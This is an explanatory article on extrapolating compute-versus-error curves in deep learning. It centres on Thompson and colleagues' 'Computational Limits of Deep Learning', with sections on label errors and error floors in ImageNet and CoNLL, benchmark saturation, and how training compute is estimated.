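# Extrapolating compute-versus-error curves fitted to deep learning benchmarks

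## What the 2020 study did and what it concluded

A compute-versus-error curve relates the amount of computation used to train a machine learning model to its error rate on a standard test. Researchers fit such curves to past results and extend them to estimate how much computation further progress would require. On 10 July 2020, Neil Thompson, Kristjan Greenewald, Keeheon Lee and Gabriel Manso posted *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, a much-debated example. They used 1,058 research papers to work out how the computing needs of deep learning had grown as its results improved. They concluded that progress "along current lines" was rapidly becoming "economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable".

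Thompson was a research scientist at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), and Greenewald was a researcher at a laboratory that MIT runs jointly with IBM. Lee taught at Yonsei University in Seoul. Manso was a software engineering student at the University of Brasília and a research assistant at MIT.

### Benchmarks, error and compute

Deep learning trains neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a large number of adjustable values, or parameters. During training, a computer runs examples through the network many times and adjusts the parameters to improve its answers. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A gigaflop is a billion FLOPs.

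A benchmark is a fixed test set with a scoring rule, which lets teams compare models they built separately. The study relies most on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that crowd workers sorted into 1,000 classes. Its usual score is top-1 error, the share of test images for which the model's first answer differs from the recorded label. The best top-1 error at the time of writing was 11.5%, or 1,150 wrong answers per 10,000 test photographs. The study defines performance as one divided by the error rate, so halving the error doubles the performance.

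*Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2021), an article in IEEE Spectrum, gives an example of how much more compute such a gain required. AlexNet, the network that established deep learning's reputation on ImageNet in 2012, trained for five to six days on two graphics processors. By 2018, NASNet-A had half AlexNet's error rate but used more than 1,000 times as much compute. Better hardware accounted for only a sixfold increase. The rest came from using more processors or running them for longer, both of which cost money.

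The case also shows why the authors measured progress against compute rather than time. When the best ImageNet error was plotted by year, the trend pointed to 5% by about 2025, with no sign of difficulty. Plotting the same models' error against compute shows how much larger each increase in compute had to be than the one before. In a research brief with the same title as the paper, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) estimated that the computing power behind cutting-edge systems grew roughly tenfold a year between 2012 and 2019, far faster than chips improved.

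### Why a straight line means a power law

Either of two models may be unusually good or bad for its size, so a regression uses many to establish a trend. Ordinary regression finds the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the data points. For ImageNet, the 2020 version has 51 points, each a published model with its error and estimated compute.

The authors drew the line on logarithmic axes, where each equal step along an axis is a multiplication (by ten, say) and not an addition. Suppose compute C grows as performance P to some power α:

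C = k × P^α

where k is a constant. Taking logarithms of both sides, and putting 1/E for P, where E is the error rate, gives

log E = (log k)/α − (1/α) × log C

This is the equation of a straight line with slope −1/α. A straight line on two logarithmic axes corresponds to a power law, also called the polynomial form in the study, and the scaling exponent α can be calculated from its slope. The higher α is, the more compute it takes to reduce error by a given factor.

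The 2020 version has a slope of −0.11 for ImageNet. One divided by 0.11 is about 9, which gives the paper's best-known finding, that compute scales as the ninth power of performance. Halving the error doubles the performance, so it takes 2^9 = 512 times the compute. Halving it again takes another factor of 512, or about 260,000 times the original compute. A tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by 10^−0.11, or about 0.78, removing only about 22% of the errors. With an exponent of 4, which the authors offered as a theoretical lower bound, halving the error would take 16 times the compute.

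### The steps of the projection

The 2020 study went from a collection of papers to a prediction in seven steps, and each involved a choice that someone else could have made differently.

1. Choose a benchmark and an error rate to aim for. The authors set two targets for each of five benchmarks; for ImageNet these were 5% and 1%.
2. Collect models. The authors searched a public preprint archive by task and benchmark, read the papers by hand and checked the scores against a website that tracks published results.
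3. Measure the compute behind each model. Many papers do not report it, so the authors estimated it in two ways. Network operations are the operations the network itself performs, which the 2020 version counts for a single pass through the network. Hardware burden is the number of processors times their rated speed times the running time.
4. Choose the shape of the curve. Besides the power law the authors tried an exponential form, on which compute grows exponentially with performance. It fitted about as well and gave far larger projections.
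5. Fit the curve to the collected models and read off the exponent.
6. Decide how to treat efficiency gains, meaning the yearly fall in the compute that a given error requires as methods improve. The authors tested a yearly trend in a supplementary regression and found that it left the estimated dependence on compute unchanged.
7. Convert the projected compute into money and carbon emissions.

A mistake at an early step affects the final estimate, and the exponent magnifies it. If the true exponent for ImageNet were 8 instead of 9, halving the error rate would require 256 times the compute instead of 512, and the gap would widen with every further halving.

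### The headline results

ImageNet was one of five tasks. For the other four, the authors counted the shortfall from a perfect score as the error. The table shows their figures for the power-law form, the more optimistic of the two. The last column is the compute they projected for the first target divided by the compute they gave for the best model of 2020. They rounded both figures to powers of ten, so the ratio is accurate only to within about a factor of ten.

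| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Best error in 2020 | First target | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Classify a photograph | 11.5% | 5% | 10^5 |
| MS COCO | Find, box and name the objects in a photograph | 46.7% | 30% | 10^9 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | Answer questions about Wikipedia articles | 4.6% | 2% | 10^2 |
| CoNLL 2003 | Mark the names of people, places and organisations in news text | 6.5% | 2% | 10^30 |
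| WMT 2014 | Translate English into French | 54.4% | 30% | 10^11 |

The projected increases in compute vary enormously. The hundredfold increase for SQuAD equals about two years' growth for the largest systems at the pace of 2012 to 2019. Nobody could supply the 10^30-fold increase for CoNLL, and that figure comes from a curve fitted to 13 models. The research brief gives exponents between 7.7 and 50 for the areas other than image recognition. "Unsustainable" therefore fairly describes most of the projections but not all of them, and the strength of the evidence also varies widely.

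The paper highlighted its estimate for ImageNet, that reaching 5% error would take about 10^5 times more compute. This estimate does not follow from the ninth-power relationship between compute and performance, although readers often see the two together. Going from 11.5% to 5% error improves performance by a factor of 11.5/5 = 2.3. With an exponent of 9, compute would grow by 2.3^9, or about 1,800 times, which is smaller than 10^5 by a factor of more than 50. This calculation is not in the paper, and it uses the paper's rounded coefficients.

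The projected factor of 10^5 matches the fit that used hardware burden, the other measure of compute. The authors fitted a slope of −0.07 to 13 ImageNet models, which implies an exponent of 1/0.07, or about 14.3, and 2.3^14.3 is roughly 150,000. The projection therefore appears to come from those 13 models and to describe whole training runs. The ninth power comes from 51 models and describes the operations in one pass through the network.

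### What the authors claimed

Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay for these training runs. They wrote in the 2020 version that the hardware, environmental and monetary costs would be prohibitive, and that enormous effort was already going into avoiding them. They meant the projections to "provide a scale for the efficiency improvements" needed to reach the targets. For 5% error on ImageNet, better chips, better algorithms and any other advances would together have to improve efficiency by a factor of about 10^5.

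They added what they called a stronger statement, that on current trends "it will not be possible for deep learning to hit these benchmarks". They repeated the condition in their conclusion, writing that important milestones become impossible "if current trajectories hold". So either the field finds ways to improve performance without using ever more compute, or performance stagnates. MIT CSAIL's announcement of the work, *The computational limits of deep learning*, presented the same alternative near the top.

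The authors considered several ways to reduce the computing power needed, including specialised chips, network compression, automated searches for smaller designs, and other kinds of machine learning. They judged that the savings so far were too small to offset the growth they had measured. They found some encouragement in the gap between the ninth power and their theoretical fourth power, since it might mean that large improvements remained undiscovered.

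A year later, in the IEEE Spectrum article, Thompson and colleagues asked whether it was reasonable to extrapolate over so many orders of magnitude, and answered "Yes and no." They thought it was reasonable as a way to convey the size of the problem, but unreasonable for anyone who assumed that researchers would follow the curve to its end, which they did not assume. Manso still made the projection conditional on that assumption in a 2024 conference talk. Gill (2024), in *CCC @ AAAS*, quoted him as saying that the projection is based on the assumption that "we won't do anything to prevent this from happening".

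A conclusion in this form is hard to refute as a whole, because it is consistent both with progress slowing and with progress continuing through more efficient methods. Events can contradict only the estimates of how much more compute a given error rate requires, and therefore how large the efficiency gains have to be. If 5% error on ImageNet needed a few hundred times more compute instead of 100,000 times, much smaller efficiency gains would be enough for progress to continue.

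The person who opened a forum thread on *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* inferred that AI capable of threatening humanity was probably further off than current AI capabilities alone would suggest, because rising costs would slow the field down. The paper does not make this claim, and its five curves of benchmark error are not enough to support it.

### The 2022 revision

On 27 July 2022 Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues replaced *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* with a heavily revised version. The survey grew to 1,527 papers and added face detection, image generation and pose estimation, but they could not fit curves for these areas because too few papers reported their compute. They also began counting network operations over the whole of training instead of per pass.

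The ImageNet exponent rose from 9 in the 2020 version to about 12 in the 2022 version when measured by network operations, but fell from about 14 to 10.8 when measured by hardware burden. The best ImageNet error had meanwhile fallen to 9.0%, closer to the 5% target, and the estimated extra compute needed to reach that target fell from about 10^5 times to 567 times. The conclusion was still that the targets were out of reach, but the wording of the condition changed from "along current trends" to "without substantial efficiency improvements".

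The revision also adds a section defending the method against a rival line of research, scaling-law studies, in which one team trains a single design at several sizes and measures how the error falls. The writer Gwern had criticised the 2020 version within a week of its release for ignoring a dozen such papers. Thompson and colleagues replied in 2022 that experiments on one design miss other researchers' innovations, while a curve through many teams' models captures them. In the forum thread, Gwern granted that they now acknowledged the earlier work and tried to defend their "very different approach", but was not impressed.

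## Choosing a benchmark and an error target that can be reached

A power law falls towards zero without levelling off, so the fitted curve gives a finite amount of compute for any error target above zero. In the 2022 version of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, the ImageNet curve gives 10^26 FLOP for 5% error and 10^33 FLOP for 1%.

Some ImageNet photographs have the wrong label, and others show several objects although the scoring accepts only one answer. Even a model that recognised everything perfectly would be marked wrong on some of these. The error that remains however much compute a model uses is called the error floor, and a target below it cannot be reached.

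The 2022 version analyzed only benchmarks with "exact right and wrong answers", so that error rates would be precise. Careful annotators can check whether a benchmark meets that condition by relabeling its test items.

### How many ImageNet labels are wrong

ImageNet's organisers collected photographs with search queries and asked crowd workers to confirm that each one showed what the query named. The recorded label therefore often names what was searched for rather than the most prominent object in the picture.

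Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 images of the validation set, on which researchers usually report ImageNet scores. They trained seven annotators, who worked through the 1,000 classes in groups of related ones. For each class the annotators first studied its photographs and wrote a working definition. They then drew a box around every object that stood out on first viewing and belonged to one of the classes. Software suggested boxes and likely classes, which the annotators could reject. The results fall into four groups:

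| Recorded label | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and the only valid one | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Correct, but other labels are valid too | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Wrong, and another class fits | 4,150 | 8.3% |
| Wrong, and none of the 1,000 classes fits | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The last two rows add up to the paper's headline figure, that about 12% of the labels are wrong.

In March, the same group had published a smaller study, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). They relabelled 625 classes, or 31,250 images, leaving out most wild animals because telling similar species apart takes expert knowledge. They found no valid class for 4.3% of the images, which they round to about 5%, and a wrong label on roughly another 9.5%. These figures agree well with those from the larger study, but the same team produced both using the same method, so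 neither study independently confirms the other.

The new labels also contain mistakes. When Kisel and colleagues showed annotators the hardest images again, with anonymous suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o and other sources, the annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own in about half of the disputed cases. The number of images with several valid labels also depends on the instructions for what counts as valid, and so does any estimate of the floor. Volkov and colleagues found several valid labels on a third of all images, compared with between 11% and 22% in four earlier relabelling projects.

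### Why the floor is not a hard wall

By 2022 the best ImageNet model had an error of 9.0%, even though 12% of the labels are wrong. This is possible because a model can learn to repeat the annotators' mistakes. The class "tiger cat", for example, contains striped tabby cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. If the training photographs mix these animals in the same way, a model trained on them will label a tiger "tiger cat" and be scored as correct. A model cannot learn one-off slips, such as misclicks, because they follow no pattern. These unpredictable labels set the lowest error a model can reach, and relabelling alone does not show how many there are.

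To reach 5% error, a model must give the recorded label on 47,500 of the 50,000 images, but that label is valid on only 43,964. A model that matched all of those would still have to repeat the wrong label on 3,536 of the other 6,036 images, or 59%. For 1% error, it would have to repeat the wrong label on 5,536 of them, or 92%. These calculations are not in the paper but follow from its counts.

Current models already repeat many wrong labels. EVA-02, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, gives the recorded label on 90.73% of the images, or about 45,365. On the images whose recorded label is valid, it gives a valid answer about 42,570 times, so it can match the recorded label on at most that many of them. At least 2,795 or so of its matches must therefore be wrong labels, which is at least 46% of all the wrong labels in the set.

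Some of these matches may be reasonable guesses. If a photograph shows an animal outside the 1,000 classes, it is natural to pick the nearest class, and the annotators may have done the same. For the 1,886 images with no valid class, the published scores imply that EVA-02 gives the recorded label on about 75%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that was not built around ImageNet's labels, on about 40%. EVA-02's lead is 35 points on these images, compared with 19 on the others. Most of the extra lead probably comes from EVA-02 having learned the labelling habits.

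A model might therefore reach the 5% target, but part of its score would come from reproducing labeling mistakes. To reach 1%, it would have to reproduce almost all of them. It would also have to predict which label was recorded for each of the 15,279 images with several valid labels, since choosing among those labels at random would miss the recorded one at least half the time and add at least 15 percentage points of error. The 10^33 FLOP in the 2022 version is thus an estimate of the compute needed to predict the labels chosen by the original project's crowd workers almost perfectly, if that is possible at all.

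### Scores on corrected labels

Correcting the labels raises accuracy most for models that depend least on ImageNet's training data. Volkov and colleagues left out the images with no valid class and found that GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02's rose only from 91.33% to 91.38%. In the March exercise, the changes ranged from −0.1 points for EVA-02 to +10.8 for PaliGemma 2, a smaller model from Google. Part of PaliGemma 2's gain comes from the scoring, because Kisel and colleagues counted every answer as correct when an image had no valid class, which can raise a model's accuracy by up to 4.3 points.

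In the March data, EVA-02 was right on 90.1% of images by the old labels and 90.0% by the new ones, but on only 84.4% by both. Its score barely changed because it lost credit for nearly 6% of the images and gained credit for about as many others.

Scores on multi-label data can't be compared directly with the older single-label scores because multi-label scoring is more lenient. If a picture shows a desk, a keyboard and a mouse, any of the three answers counts. How lenient the scoring is depends on who labelled the images. Volkov and colleagues also scored EVA-02 on label sets that three earlier teams had made for all or part of the validation images. By the original labels, its error was between 9.2% and 9.3% on each team's images. By the teams' own labels, it was 8.6%, 3.7% and 15.3%, so the model met the 5% target on only one of the three sets.

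Removing the doubtful images does not solve the problem either. In an earlier paper by the same group, *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025), EVA-02's error was 4.6% on the 73% of validation images whose labels annotators had agreed on, and just under 10% on the full set. The authors warn against comparing the two figures, because images that people agree on are also easier to recognise.

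The error target and the fitted curve must use the same labels. A curve fitted to scores on the 2012 labels can't be used to estimate the error rate on corrected labels. To estimate that, a researcher would have to rescore every model in the fit against the corrected labels, which requires the models' answers for individual images, not just their published error rates.

### The other four benchmarks

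On the study's other benchmarks, error is the shortfall from a perfect score, so what a target means depends on what a perfect score would require.

| Benchmark | Score | What a perfect score requires | Error targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | Exact match: the share of answers identical to an accepted answer | The annotators' exact wording every time | 2% and 1% |
| CoNLL 2003 | F1: the harmonic mean of precision (the share of marked names that are right) and recall (the share of names present that the model found) | Every name, with the recorded boundaries and type, and nothing else | 2% and 1% |
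| MS COCO | Box average precision, averaged over required overlaps from 50% to 95% | The right classes, and boxes that almost coincide with the annotators' | 30% and 10% |
| WMT 2014 | BLEU: the overlap of words and short phrases with a reference translation, with a penalty for brevity | A translation identical to the reference | 30% (first target, 2020 version) |

The supplement to the 2020 version of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* reports a human exact-match score of 82.3% on SQuAD, which is an error of 17.7%. The best model in the 2022 version scored 90.6%, so human error is evidently not the lower limit, probably for the same reason as on ImageNet. If the accepted answer is "10 km" and a person writes "10 km away", exact match counts the answer as wrong even though the person understood the passage. A model trained on thousands of the annotators' answers can learn how long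 those answers tend to be. To reach the 2% error target, a model would have to give the accepted wording 98% of the time, compared with 82% for people, and much of that gap has little to do with reading comprehension.

The SQuAD target also seems to have changed its meaning between versions. Both versions set it at 2% error, but the best error so far was 4.6% in the 2020 version and 9.4% in the 2022 version, although the best model cannot have got worse. The 2022 version states that it uses exact match. The 2020 version probably used F1, which gives credit for partly matching answers and on which people score 91.2%.

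Several teams have corrected the labels of the CoNLL test set, which consists of newswire stories from 1996. *CrossWeigh* (Wang et al., 2019) had two trained annotators check each sentence and corrected mistakes in 5.4% of them. *CleanCoNLL* (Rücker and Akbik, 2023) linked names to Wikipedia articles, which showed whether "China" meant the country or its football team, and used models trained on part of the data to flag suspicious labels in the rest. It changed 7.0% of the labels overall and 9.4% in the test set. On the original data, 47% of a leading model's apparent errors were actually correct answers. On the corrected data this share was 6%, and the best F1 score was 97.1%.

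That is an error of 2.9%, not far from the 2% target. The 2022 version reported a best error of 5.4% and a scaling exponent of 37.2 for CoNLL, which its authors call preliminary. At that exponent, reducing the error from 5.4% to 2.9% would take (5.4/2.9)^37.2, or about 10^10, times as much compute. The two error rates come from different labels, so comparing them is not a fair test of the curve. But the comparison does show how much of the projected compute can be due to faults in the test set that a few annotators can fix.

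Correcting only the test labels has a smaller effect. In *Named Entity Recognition*, Stanislawek and colleagues (2019) corrected only the test labels that their whole team was sure were wrong, and the score of the best of their five models rose from 92.8% to 93.8%. Rücker and Akbik also corrected the training data, so their models no longer learned the old mistakes.

Some of those mistakes are easy to learn. In fixtures such as "ANAHEIM AT BUFFALO", the original annotators marked the second team as a place throughout the training and test data. Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (2024), in *CoNLL#*, count 41 cases. Others look almost impossible to learn, such as a sentence break that splits "National Basketball Association" in two. The corrected versions also differ in convention. *CoNLL#* follows the original guidelines, which treat a national team named after its country as a place, whereas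 *CleanCoNLL* treats it as an organisation, so a model can't score perfectly on both.

The strictest part of the COCO score requires the model's box to overlap the annotator's by 95%, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area. If an object is 20 pixels square and the model's box is shifted one pixel sideways, the shared area is 380 pixels and the combined area is 420, so the overlap is 90% and the box fails. On small objects, boxes drawn by two careful people would often differ by enough to fail the same test. The lowest reachable error must therefore be well above zero, and the 10% target is more doubtful than the 30% one. Finding the actual limit would require comparing boxes drawn by independent annotators.

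BLEU scores a translation by its resemblance to a reference, but a sentence usually has many good translations. The 2020 supplement notes that even a human translator may not reach a score of 1, so it makes little sense to call the distance from 1 an error rate. A human translator might also miss the 30% target. The 2022 version has no projection for translation because the models' compute varied too little to estimate a slope.

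### Saturation

A benchmark can stop distinguishing good models well before their error reaches its floor. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the leading models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score it appears to allow. If the models are tied but still far below that ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation, which a new kind of model may end. It does not use human performance as the ceiling, because models can exceed it and still differ from one another.

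The saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty of the scores. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 showed high or very high saturation. Age and a small test set were the most consistent predictors of saturation, although age alone had only a modest effect. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those older than five. Secret test questions made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had them.

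The index measures uncertainty from the size of the test set. ImageNet's has 50,000 images, so the standard error of a 91% score is only about 0.13 points, and a lead of half a point is rarely due to chance. Such a lead may still not reflect better recognition. Volkov and colleagues found that EfficientNetV2, trained on ImageNet, led the largest SigLIP 2 model, trained on captioned pictures, by 0.3 points on the old labels but trailed it by 0.8 points on the new ones.

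An error floor affects the fitted exponent as well as the choice of target. Suppose a benchmark has a floor of 4%, and the rest of the error follows a power law with an exponent of 4, so that halving it takes 16 times the compute. A model with 12% error has 8 points that compute can remove. Sixteen times the compute cuts these to 4, which brings the measured error down to 8%. Anyone who ignores the floor will calculate an exponent of log 16 / log 1.5, or 6.8. The next factor of 16 takes the measured error from 8% to 6%, and the apparent exponent rises to 9.6. Progress seems to get harder, although the underlying relationship has not changed.

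The bias can also run the other way if larger models are better at learning labelling habits, because their error then falls faster than their ability improves and the fitted exponent is too low. A slope fitted to models near the ceiling combines both effects with real progress, and published scores alone are not enough to separate them. Adding a floor to the fitted equation addresses the first effect but not the one from labelling habits.

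### Checks before setting a target

A few checks, most of them cheap beside a large training run, would catch the problems above.

1. Work out what a perfect score requires. If good answers can fall short of it, as with BLEU, score several independent human answers in the same way and set the target in relation to them.
2. Relabel a random sample of the test set without showing annotators the recorded labels. If about 5% of the labels are wrong, 1,800 items are enough to estimate the share to within one percentage point. Have a second group repeat part of the work, because people's disagreements with each other show how far the estimate can be trusted.
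3. Compare the target with the share of wrong labels. If a share w is wrong and the target is a lower error rate T, a model has to repeat at least (w − T)/w of the wrong labels. When that fraction is large, choose a higher target or correct the labels.
4. If the labels change, score every model in the fit again under one rule, including the rule for items with no valid answer.
5. Check that the gaps between the leading models are larger than the uncertainty in their scores, and that the order of the models survives on the relabelled sample. If it does not, use a harder or larger benchmark. Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark designers to decide in advance when to revise or retire a test, and someone planning a projection can likewise fix the point beyond which new scores no longer enter the fit.

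## Collecting results and measuring the compute behind them

Each point on a compute-versus-error curve requires a model's error and the compute used to achieve it. Researchers almost always publish the error, but most don't report the compute. This limits how many models a curve can include, and anyone fitting one has to estimate some of the missing figures.

### From papers to data points

Thompson and colleagues drew on 1,058 papers for the 2020 version of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, but obtained only 51 models for the ImageNet curve for network operations and between 13 and 33 for each hardware-burden curve. For the 2022 version, they found 1,527 papers describing 785 models. Only 194 of those models, about a quarter, had enough detail to estimate compute by either measure.

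| Benchmark | Papers (2022) | Models (2022) | Models with a compute estimate (2022) | Models in the curves (2022) | Models in the curves (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 309 | 208 | 105 | 80 for network operations, 104 for hardware burden | 51 for network operations, 13 for hardware burden |
| MS COCO | 277 | 116 | 20 | 20 | 33 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 147 | 41 | 12 | 12 | 16 |
| CoNLL 2003 | 247 | 54 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
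| WMT 2014 (English to French) | 96 | 42 | 14 | No curve | 13 |

Half of the ImageNet models had a compute estimate, compared with 15% of the models on all other benchmarks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, one of the 94 models had an estimate.

The wider search did not enlarge the samples for benchmarks other than ImageNet. The COCO sample shrank from 33 models to 20, and its exponent fell from about 50 to 16. Newer detectors may explain part of that change, but with so few points, a handful of models can strongly affect the slope.

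### How 36 measurements became 104

The 2022 hardware-burden curve for ImageNet has 104 observations, but the data table lists a hardware burden for only 36 models. According to the supplement, when the authors knew a model's network operations but not its hardware details, they estimated its hardware burden using a regression line fitted to models that had both measures. The table lists network operations for 80 models, 11 of which also have a hardware burden, so conversion would add 69 models and bring the total to 105, one more than the curve has. The 20 COCO observations consist of 13 measured and 7 converted values. No COCO model had both measures, so the authors used the ImageNet line there too.

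About two-thirds of the points on the ImageNet hardware curve are thus converted values, which depend on a line that seems to be based on 11 models. The conversion also links the two ImageNet results. If the line implies that hardware burden grows as network operations to the power b, then for the converted models the exponent measured by hardware burden is b times the exponent measured by network operations, whatever hardware the teams actually used. The two published exponents, 12.1 and 10.8, roughly agree, but they are not fully separate measurements, because only about 25 of the 104 models are missing from the first curve.

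### Counting operations

The 2022 formula for network operations is

epochs × FLOP per network pass × passes per epoch

An epoch is one run through the training data, and a pass takes one example through the network. The authors calculate this product for pre-training (on a different, usually larger dataset), training and fine-tuning (a final adjustment to the task), then add the results.

Suppose a network needs 4 billion multiply-adds to classify a photograph, and trains for 90 epochs on ImageNet's roughly 1.2 million training images. A multiply-add is two operations, so one forward pass takes 8 billion FLOP. The forward passes in training take 90 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.2 × 10^6), or about 8.6 × 10^17 FLOP. Each forward pass in training is followed by a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as much arithmetic. Counting the backward passes would triple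 the total to about 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP.

The formula does not specify whether a "network pass" includes this step. Leaving it out for every model would shift all the points equally on a logarithmic axis and leave the slope unchanged. Inconsistent counting is worse. The authors mention, for example, that some papers confuse multiply-adds with FLOPs, which can throw an estimate off by a factor of two.

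The single-pass count in the 2020 version would be 8 billion for this network whether it trains for 90 epochs or 300, and whether or not it first trains on millions of other pictures. The ninth power therefore leaves out any growth in the length of training. This omission matters most for the leading models. NoisyStudent, the best ImageNet model in the 2020 version, trained for six days on about 1,000 TPUs, Google's machine learning chips. AlexNet had trained for roughly as long on two graphics processors (GPUs).

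Some of the per-pass values were themselves estimates. If a paper gave a network's number of parameters but not its operations, the authors inferred the operations from a second regression, fitted to models for which they knew both. The two numbers don't always rise together. An image network applies the same parameters at many positions, so a higher resolution adds operations without adding parameters. A sparse network uses only a small part of its parameters at a time. In an extreme case among language models, Google's GShard-600B has 3.5 times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3 but took about one twenty-fourth of the compute to train, according to Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*.

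### Counting processor time

Hardware burden is the number of processors multiplied by their rated speed and the running time, again added up over the three stages. Outside image classification, papers give these details more often than operation counts. But the rated speed is a maximum, and real training runs well below it.

The larger version of the Transformer, a 2017 translation model whose design later language models adopted, trained for 3.5 days (302,400 seconds) on eight NVIDIA P100 processors. Patterson and colleagues give the chip's peak speed as 19 trillion operations per second, so the hardware burden is 8 × (19 × 10^12) × 302,400, or 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP. They measured an average speed of 6.7 trillion operations per second, which gives 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP, about a third as much.

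If every training run reached the same share of its hardware's peak speed, the slope would be unaffected, but that share varies. In their measurements, it ranges from 20% for GPT-3 to 63% for the same Transformer on Google's TPU v2. One of two runs with equal hardware burdens could therefore perform about three times as much arithmetic as the other.

The rating also depends on the number format. The 2020 version uses single-precision (32-bit) ratings. The P100's 19 trillion is its half-precision rating, and its single-precision rating is half that, so the same run would count as 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP under the 2020 convention. The researchers noted in 2022 that papers generally omit the precision and often give imprecise running times. Such errors scatter the points and can also change the slope.

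### Which runs to count

Both formulas cover only the stages that produced the finished model, not the earlier failed runs and trial settings. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, examined the development logs of a language-processing model that Strubell had built with other colleagues. Over 172 days the project ran 4,789 training jobs, some of which crashed within minutes. The project used 239,942 GPU hours in total, about 2,000 times the 120 needed to train the model once.

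That ratio is probably much lower for very large models, because nobody can repeat a month-long run thousands of times. Patterson and colleagues mention one project in which exploration used about as much compute as the final training. If the ratio does fall with size, leaving out development understates the compute of small models more than that of large ones, which makes compute seem to rise faster with performance than it did. Two projects are too few to establish this, and hardly any papers report development compute.

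Pre-training raises a different problem, because many models can share it. BERT, a Google language model, took four days to pre-train on 16 TPU chips, after which other teams could adapt it to SQuAD, CoNLL and many other tasks with little extra compute. The 2022 formula counts all of the pre-training compute for every model that uses it. This is appropriate for estimating the compute needed to reach an error rate from scratch, but it overstates the compute needed by a team that downloads the pre-trained model.

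### The search behind the Evolved Transformer

Architecture search can use far more compute than training the final model. A program trains many candidate designs, compares them and keeps the best. Google researchers used such a search to find the Evolved Transformer, published in 2019. Both versions of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* cite this search as an extreme case that used more than 2 million GPU hours.

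A footnote in the 2022 version of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* discusses whether to count the compute used in architecture searches. Some researchers would leave it out because a search makes the resulting model more efficient to run. The authors accepted that benefit but replied that a search is still "part of the initial training cost". Their formulas have no term for search compute, so it is unclear how they treated other models found by search, such as NASNet.

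The figure of 2 million hours comes from Strubell and colleagues. The Google team had reported 979 million training steps. Strubell and colleagues assumed that each step took as long as a step of the large Transformer, which needed 84 hours for 300,000 steps on eight P100s. That gave 274,120 hours on eight processors, or 2.2 million GPU hours. Their cost table also includes an estimate of 32,623 TPU hours, based on the speed the Google team reported for its own chips, which would cost less than a twentieth as much.

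In 2021 Patterson and colleagues, including the researchers behind the search, explained the discrepancy. To save time, the search had compared designs on a smaller task. It used the base version of the Transformer, which cuts the compute per step by a factor of 2.3, and a batch size of 4,096 instead of 32,768, which cuts it by another factor of 8. The first estimate was therefore about 18.7 times too high, and the search would have taken roughly 117,000 hours on P100s. After also accounting for Google's more efficient chips and data centre, they concluded that the emissions estimate was 88 times too high.

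Google stood to benefit from a lower figure, but the correction relies on settings described in the original 2019 paper, and its acknowledgements credit Strubell with suggestions. The 2022 version of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* cites the correction elsewhere but still gives 2 million GPU hours.

Even the corrected figure for the search, 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP, is about 280 times the 1.03 × 10^19 FLOP needed to train the medium-sized Evolved Transformer once. Counting the search would move that model's point almost two and a half orders of magnitude along the compute axis. But Google also used the design for Meena, a chatbot whose training took 1.12 × 10^23 FLOP, and the search would add less than 3% to that total. Patterson and colleagues estimate that using the design for Meena alone saved 15 times the emissions the search produced.

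Later searches found better designs without using more compute. According to *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), the Evolved Transformer trained about 1.3 times faster than the original Transformer at equal quality, and Primer, which Google found in 2021, trained 4.2 times faster. Based on the figures in *Primer* (2021), the search for Primer took about 1,146 TPU days, compared with 1,360 for the Evolved Transformer.

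Thompson and colleagues wanted to know how much compute the whole field uses to lower an error rate, and counting automated design searches makes sense for that purpose. But each search should count once, however many models use its result, and the experiments people ran by hand to find other designs should count too. Otherwise, a design found by automated search seems to have taken more compute mainly because the compute used to find it is easier to document.

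### Which models have compute figures

The quarter of models with a compute estimate is unlikely to be representative. A team that has built an efficient image classifier has a reason to publish its operation count, and a team that has trained a very large system often describes the hardware. Researchers with an ordinary model have less reason to do either. Checking whether models with compute figures have lower errors than other models from the same year would test part of this with existing data.

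Estimates of how fast training compute has grown can depend heavily on which models are included. The tenfold yearly growth that Thompson and colleagues quote comes from an OpenAI analysis of 15 systems, in which compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) analysed 123 notable systems and found a doubling about every six months since 2010, or roughly fourfold growth a year. They attribute the difference partly to the earlier analysis treating ordinary and exceptionally large systems as one trend.

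Better reporting of compute would help more than better methods of estimating it. In 2019, Strubell and colleagues asked researchers to publish training times and a hardware-independent measure of compute. Patterson and colleagues asked for processor counts, training time and energy use. Major conferences introduced checklists for experimental details, but in 2022 Thompson and colleagues found that most papers still gave no information on compute.

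### Sources available in 2026

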